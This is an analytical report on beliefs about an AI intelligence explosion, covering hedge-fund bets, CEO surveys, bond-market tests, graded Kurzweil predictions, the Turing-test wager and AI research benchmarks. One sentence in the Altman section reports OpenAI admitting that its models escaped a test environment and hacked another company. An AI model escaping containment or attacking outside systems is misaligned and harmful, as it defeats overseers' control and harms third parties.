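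His largest holding, Anthropic, is better evidence of his beliefs than memory chips. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that the fund expects Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Analysts expected total revenue of about $130 billion for 2027. A growing company's annualised revenue at the end of a year is higher than its total for that year. But even if Anthropic's sales tripled steadily during 2027, a total of $130 billion would imply an annualised rate of only about $215 billion by December, just over half the low end of the fund's forecast.

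Aschenbrenner also warned that superintelligence could erode the advantages of Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Apple, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Hedgefonds von Aschenbrenner verliert stark, bleibt aber profitabel* (2026). By the spring, the fund had already taken large hedges against Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Der Aktionär's *Nvidia* (2026), whereas someone who simply expected an AI boom would probably want to own Nvidia. Even so, Aschenbrenner evidently thinks he could be completely wrong, since he has paid off the fund's debts and promised that it will survive if he is.

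### Sam Altman's two statements

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". As the mechanism, he pointed to AI making AI researchers more productive, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he expected investment in data centres and robots to add further feedback. He predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots able to do useful physical work might arrive in 2027. He thought the change would feel gradual to people living through it.

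Thirteen months later, on the *Relentless* podcast, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." He said he had been waiting for it all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026) notes that the episode came out days after OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

The second statement sounds stronger but is harder to test. A person can check whether robots are doing useful work by the end of 2027, but "in the singularity" doesn't refer to a specific past or future event. It also adds less than it seems to, since anyone past an event horizon is already inside it.

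OpenAI needed enormous sums on both occasions, so the phrase was useful to Altman whether or not he believed it. His comments two months later are harder to explain as fundraising. In September 2026, he said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list its shares that year, and he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made comments that led investors to worry about a slowdown in AI development. If Altman had cared only about raising money, he would have had good reason to keep quiet. His blog posts from early 2015 also show that he held similar views before he had an AI company to fund.

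### Surveys of chief executives

Surveys cover many more people than these three, but the questions vary so much that the answers do not form a series.

| Survey | Sample | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, June 2023 | 119 chief executives | AI has the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years | 42% |
| Teneo, October–November 2025 | Over 350 chief executives | We will spend more on AI in 2026 | 68% |
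| Conference Board, published January 2026 | Over 750 chief executives | Our top AI priority is measuring the return on investment | 33% |
| IBM, February–April 2026 | 2,000 chief executives | Advanced AI is mainly driving growth | 10% |
| Yale, September 2026 | Dozens of executives | Trump was wrong to call the danger of catastrophic AI a hoax | 93% |

The 2023 Yale poll, which asked chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity, attracted the most attention. CNN's Egan reported it first. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, according to Fortune (2023). Thirty-four per cent said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, 8 per cent said five, and the other 58 per cent were not particularly worried, according to Gizmodo. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the management professor who ran the poll, called the result "pretty dark and alarming".

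The 42 per cent represents about 50 people at an invitation-only event. The wording matters even more than the sample, because a chief executive could agree that AI "has the potential" to destroy humanity whether they put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

The 2026 Yale poll has a similar problem, because rejecting the word "hoax" requires only a belief that the danger is real. The poll does show that concern had spread well beyond AI companies, since the guests included the heads of the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning. It also found that 88 per cent wanted President Trump to raise AI safety with China. jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that many executives did not want to contradict the administration in public, so they may have answered an anonymous poll more frankly.

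When surveys ask about business, chief executives sound much more cautious. In 2024, 49 per cent of those IBM surveyed expected generative AI to be driving growth by 2026. A year later the forecast had dropped to 15 per cent, and the actual figure was 10 per cent, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). But the same executives said that AI already made a quarter of their operational decisions, such as price changes and shipment routes, without human intervention, and they expected the share to reach 48 per cent by 2030. That forecast fits the belief that companies must adapt quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion before 2030, which would probably leave people few such decisions to make.

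Maruccia's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that two-thirds of the companies in the Teneo survey expected to add entry-level jobs. A chief executive who expected AI to do most intellectual work within a few years would have little reason to train new staff. Fewer than half of the companies' AI projects had paid off, yet most of the companies planned to spend more on AI. In The Conference Board's *Survey* (2026), American chief executives were the keenest to measure the return on AI, with 46 per cent calling it their top AI priority.

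Some of the spending comes from pressure rather than belief. *A Path for CEOs on AI* (Associations Now, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of chief executives surveyed by the software company Dataiku felt their jobs were at risk if they could not show clear gains from AI in 2026. It also reports a Boston Consulting Group finding that 61 per cent thought their boards were rushing into AI, and a third thought their boards overestimated which human abilities it could replace. A company under this pressure may buy AI because its board has heard of exponential change, even if the person signing the contract is sceptical.

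None of these surveys included a question about whether AI would take over AI research, so they cannot show how many chief executives expect an intelligence explosion. A better survey would have respondents estimate the probability that AI will do nearly all AI research by a given date, such as 2035.

### The interest-rate test

Bond prices offer a way to study beliefs without surveys. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. A person whose spending will grow by 30 per cent a year will be spending 14 times as much in ten years, and an extra dollar then will hardly matter. A person who expects AI to kill everyone has even less reason to save. In both cases people lend less and borrow more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

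The simplest version is a standard formula in economics called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 1. Growth of 1 per cent a year then gives a real rate of 2 per cent, close to what rich countries have today, while growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A yearly risk of extinction adds to *ρ*, so a 5 per cent risk raises the rate by about five percentage points. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a more detailed model and gives a similar rate, about 35 per cent, once growth reaches 30 per cent.

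When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such powerful AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

But few investors are certain, and uncertainty makes the expected rise much smaller. Suppose the real rate on a 30-year bond is 2 per cent in an ordinary world, and that the bond is worth nothing to its owner if explosive growth or human extinction comes before it matures, because the owner would be either too rich for the payment to matter or dead. If the probability of either outcome is *p*, the bond's price falls by the fraction *p*, and its real rate rises to about 2 per cent plus ln(1/(1 − *p*))/30.

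| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.7% |

A 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion would add only 2.3 points, and a 10 per cent chance less than half a point. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide a change that small. The test is therefore good evidence that savers don't consider an explosion nearly certain, but it can't distinguish people who give it no chance from people who give it a 10 per cent chance.

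The link between growth and interest rates has some support in the data. Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected bonds, along with professional forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. But forecasters did not expect growth of 30 per cent in any country in the data.

Some critics doubt that investors would correct interest rates if they were wrong. A reader replying to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on LessWrong argued that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Someone who borrows and spends because the end is near can enjoy the money, but one person's spending does not move the bond market. An investor could bet on higher rates and profit if others changed their minds in time, but might have to wait many years.

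Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. If AI led to a treatment that added 50 years to a person's life, people might save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth on interest rates, although the prospect of extinction would still push rates up.

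Share prices are also hard to interpret. AI could raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

### How bonds react to new AI models

Changes in interest rates may be easier to interpret than their level, since investors who learn something from a new AI model should react within weeks. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined interest rates on US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. They expected rates to rise if the releases made investors think explosive growth or extinction more likely. Rates fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

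To find out whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result as extreme as the real one came up about 4 per cent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI closer. Rates did not change significantly around the other 13, when the predicted date moved further away.

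In a simple model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. It would be strange if investors had watched AI improve for three years and concluded that growth would be 1.5 points slower, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations:

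- AI may enrich people who own shares while those who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more.
- Rich households may save most of their gains from AI, which pushes rates down.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make US government debt safer.

The price of insurance against a US government default barely moved, which is some evidence against the third explanation. If either of the others is right, investors could have expected faster growth even as rates fell, and the interest-rate test could point in the wrong direction.

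Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts more doubt on the pattern itself. He added models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Rates fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date for AGI closer and those that pushed it back. Open and closed models use similar technology, so a general belief about how powerful AI will become can't easily explain why bonds moved in opposite directions around their releases.

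Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy. Their results are consistent with this, but they found little unusual movement around the same dates in the share price of Nvidia, whose chips most of these companies use. One would expect important news about AI to affect that price too.

Corporate spending suggests much higher expectations. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from large technology companies' investment in AI that these companies expect rapid economic growth, with a great deal of uncertainty. This need not conflict with calm bond markets, because a few executives decide how many data centres to build, whereas long-term interest rates also depend on pension funds, central banks and millions of savers who may never have heard of an intelligence explosion.

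## How the forecasts have turned out

Many of the forecasts that investors and executives heard were for dates that have now passed. Kurzweil's detailed predictions for 2009 were much less accurate than he claimed, and those for 2019 were less accurate still. His best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, now looks far more plausible than most researchers thought when he made it. Yudkowsky's early predictions did not come true by their deadlines, and neither did several promises that executives heard at Singularity University.

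It is harder to judge whether an intelligence explosion has begun. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the research would keep accelerating without more people and chips.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. He first counted 108 predictions for 2009. He rated 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", a total of 94 per cent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he raised the count to 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

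Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and organised his own. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One of them graded all 172. A second group worked separately through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds. Armstrong published both sets of results in *Assessing Kurzweil* in January 2013. In 2020, he repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 graders. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

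| Graders | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong's assessors gave Kurzweil lower marks than he gave himself mainly because he read his predictions more generously. For example, he predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and defended this by citing image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors, although ordinary processors were still flat. Hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the low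 marks, because Armstrong recruited on LessWrong, whose readers were more likely than most people to take Kurzweil seriously.

Timing accounts for some of the gap. Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving?* notes that Kurzweil had expected translation software to be in common use. By his own account, nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, but several phone apps were on sale by December. He argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years, so one that was a few years early was essentially correct. That margin is reasonable for a historian, but Kurzweil developed his method to time products, and a company that launches a few years early can go bankrupt.

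The scores also depend on how graders divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives 50 per cent for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that is false, a grader who scores each one separately records four failures where Kurzweil might count one.

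Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. But nobody knows what score chance would produce, because the predictions range from the obvious to the bizarre. A proper comparison needs other people's forecasts from the same time. One reader remembered marking in the book's margins, while in high school, which predictions seemed right, but those notes would supply only one person's forecasts.

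The graders of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on five statements, rating them all false. Nearly all of these were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a convincing artificial sense of touch. He got his best marks for predicting that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a major issue despite strong encryption. His predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely failed for 2019, but seemed to come true briefly in 2020 because of the pandemic.

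Some readers suspected that Kurzweil predicted the right events but about ten years too early, or that he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Armstrong suggested regrading the 2019 predictions in 2029 and 2039 to find out. That would be a weak test, because most of the predictions describe technologies that remain available once invented, so the scores should rise over time whether or not either explanation is right.

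### The hardware curve and the date of 2029

The price of computing matters more to Kurzweil's argument than any of these predictions. In 2010, he called the growth of computing "perfectly smooth" over 110 years. His 2001 formula implies that $1,000 would buy about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, roughly his estimate for one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest consumer graphics card that year, cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, less than a hundredth of what the formula predicts. With the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, it reaches about one-seventeenth of the predicted figure.

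Kurzweil was therefore too optimistic about cheap hardware, and he expected too much from brain scans. Yet people are arguing about whether AGI has arrived three years before the date he predicted. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks it has. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI because it is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

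By that definition, Kurzweil's date may prove right or even slightly late, but the machines differ from the ones he described. Companies made up for expensive computing by connecting enormous numbers of chips, and they trained networks on human writing instead of copying the brain. His success with this date is good evidence that he understood how much computing would matter. It is weaker evidence for his 2045 forecast, which he calculated from a curve that had computing prices falling faster than they have.

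### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 can be judged by written rules, which he and Mitch Kapor agreed on in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). The stakes total $20,000. *Bet 1* names the Electronic Frontier Foundation as the recipient if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

A committee with one member for each man and a third in the middle chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and each foil for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

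1. At least two of the three judges think it is human.
2. Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

Even a computer that judges could not tell from the foils could easily fail the second condition, because it would come first or second of the four only about half the time, or somewhat more often with ties. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't state how many the computer has to pass. The committee would have to decide, and its decision could determine who wins the bet.

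Kapor set a high standard for passing the Turing test in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), where he wrote that the computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil has also refused to count a weak performance as a pass. In 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, he published a transcript to show how poor it was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims.

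UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the best experimental result so far, from Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen. Nearly 500 people each chatted with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. After five minutes, they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the difference. The researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

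GPT-4.5 scored this well only when the researchers told it to play a particular character. Without that instruction, its score fell to 36 per cent. Bergen said the programs won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. More intelligence therefore doesn't automatically help a computer pass the test, since it has to hide much of what it can do.

Judges may find it easier to identify a machine in a longer conversation. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) tested GPT-4 with no time limit. Participants took more than five minutes on average, and only one mistook it for a person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the short tests show success only at a very simple version of the imitation game, in which people perform badly.

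These experiments show that a program can fool ordinary people for a few minutes. They do not settle the bet, because its judges get two hours with each candidate, and the committee can choose judges who know how such programs fail. But GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are now old models, so their failures are weak evidence of what a computer could do in 2029. Kurzweil can call a session before then if he raises the money for it.

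Even a clear win would not settle what the computer had demonstrated. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are intelligent from those who think they have passed without being intelligent and those who think they have not passed.

### Yudkowsky's deadlines

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This was a target as much as a forecast, but the institute never built one. He also ranked nanotechnology as the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, but the self-copying machines he feared do not exist.

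His expectation, later in 2000, that a small private team could write the seed AI has also fared badly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that a leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. In 1998, he had said that with computing power equal to a brain's and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI that surpassed human scientists within five years. Companies have since spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost, and in mathematics they have arguably built what he described, but they did so by training neural networks on vast amounts of data rather than by using a design like his.

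The 2000 plan expected that companies competing to sell tools for programmers would pay for research on the way to self-improving AI, and this part of it has held up surprisingly well. Second Thoughts names Codex and Claude Code, which use AI models to carry out large projects such as writing software, as central to AI's present effects. The prediction was right about the order of events but more than a decade early.

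### What executives were promised

Diamandis told executives that deaths from driving would end within a decade. Self-driving taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the technology he was relying on works. But about 1.2 million people a year still die on the world's roads, only slightly fewer than in 2010.

Anyone could have found the problem with simple arithmetic. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles, and manufacturers sell about 90 million a year. Even if every new vehicle drove itself perfectly from tomorrow, replacing the rest would take about 17 years. An insurance executive who had planned for the end of collisions would have left the business far too soon. Software can improve by regular doubling, but cars are replaced at a steady pace, and Singularity University's lecturers tended to emphasise the doubling.

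Other forecasts from the school were no better. Melanie Swan told students in 2009 to expect a full simulation of a human brain by 2018, and nobody has produced one. None of that summer's four teams reached a billion people within ten years. Getaround came closest to lasting success, but it closed its American business in 2025 and now rents out cars only in Europe.

Sebastian Thrun's 2012 forecast that AI's abilities would become indistinguishable from people's has held up much better, and its deadline is 2032. Diamandis's remark that "everyone's core business will eventually go to zero" has no date, so nobody can judge whether it was right.

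### Is an intelligence explosion under way?

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose experiments take up half the time of a research project, and AI cuts the time for all the other work to zero. The project then takes half as long, and better AI cannot shorten it further unless it reduces the time spent on experiments. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to the next at least as quickly as the one before it did, with the same number of people and chips.

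Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI's help with research has sped up progress, because companies have also been adding chips, which could have the same effect. By Second Thoughts' estimate, the world's supply of computing power for AI has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Choosing better ones is one way for AI to make up for a shortage of chips. The paper has eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The AI model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for every contestant, wrote and ran the program. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI models with the best human attempt.

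The main measure is the amount of computing needed to reach a given result. If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours of chip time and a model reaches it after 10, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, though results varied so much between tasks that the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

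If this trend holds in the companies' own research, it is the strongest evidence so far for the mechanism behind an explosion, since doubling this efficiency helps as much as doubling the speed of the chips used for experiments. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. Both trends can hold if the last improvements are the hardest to find. A researcher who matches last year's best result in a tenth of the time may still have trouble beating it.

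The tasks were also easier to work on than much real research because each had a clear numerical score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score for four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, which the best human experts did from the start. None of the AI models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the published literature. The experts did not invent any either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

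Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. Anthropic tried to test this with another 2026 benchmark, in which the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Before discussing their choices, the experts had agreed with each other little more often than chance, so the ability is hard to measure in people as well as models.

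The models' work outside research is uneven too. In One Useful Thing, Mollick writes that he asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through. These habits matter for a feedback loop because an AI that mistakes luck for progress will have trouble improving on its own.

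These results are compatible, because AI can now direct a well-defined series of experiments more efficiently than an expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost, while people still do better at the less defined work around the experiments. That is enough to speed up research considerably. None of these tests can show whether AI is speeding up its own improvement, since they measure how good the models are and not why they improved. To find out, a company would have to estimate how much of each year's progress came from additional chips and staff, subtract it, and see whether the remainder was still growing faster every year.

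### What forecasters now expect

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model. The estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that a trend measured on single chips also holds for research using thousands of chips.

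The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has come close to the same view. In a video essay on 13 November 2026, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away". He also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, or more.

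In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two men disagree about the most likely outcome, but neither rules out an explosion within three years.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
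| Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation | Superintelligence | Late 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AGI | 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats most top professionals' level in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The exact milestone is AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every such occupation, and the panel assumed it would arrive this century.

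The word "every" accounts for some of the gap with Patel's date, because a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years after AI had taken over AI research. The timing of the poll may account for some of the rest. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved a long series of famous mathematical problems, and Patel gives the speed of that progress as a major reason for changing his mind. Fisher and Severini attribute such disagreements mainly to different views of history, but Patel's forecast moved by years within a few months because of new results, so at least some of the disagreement depends on evidence.
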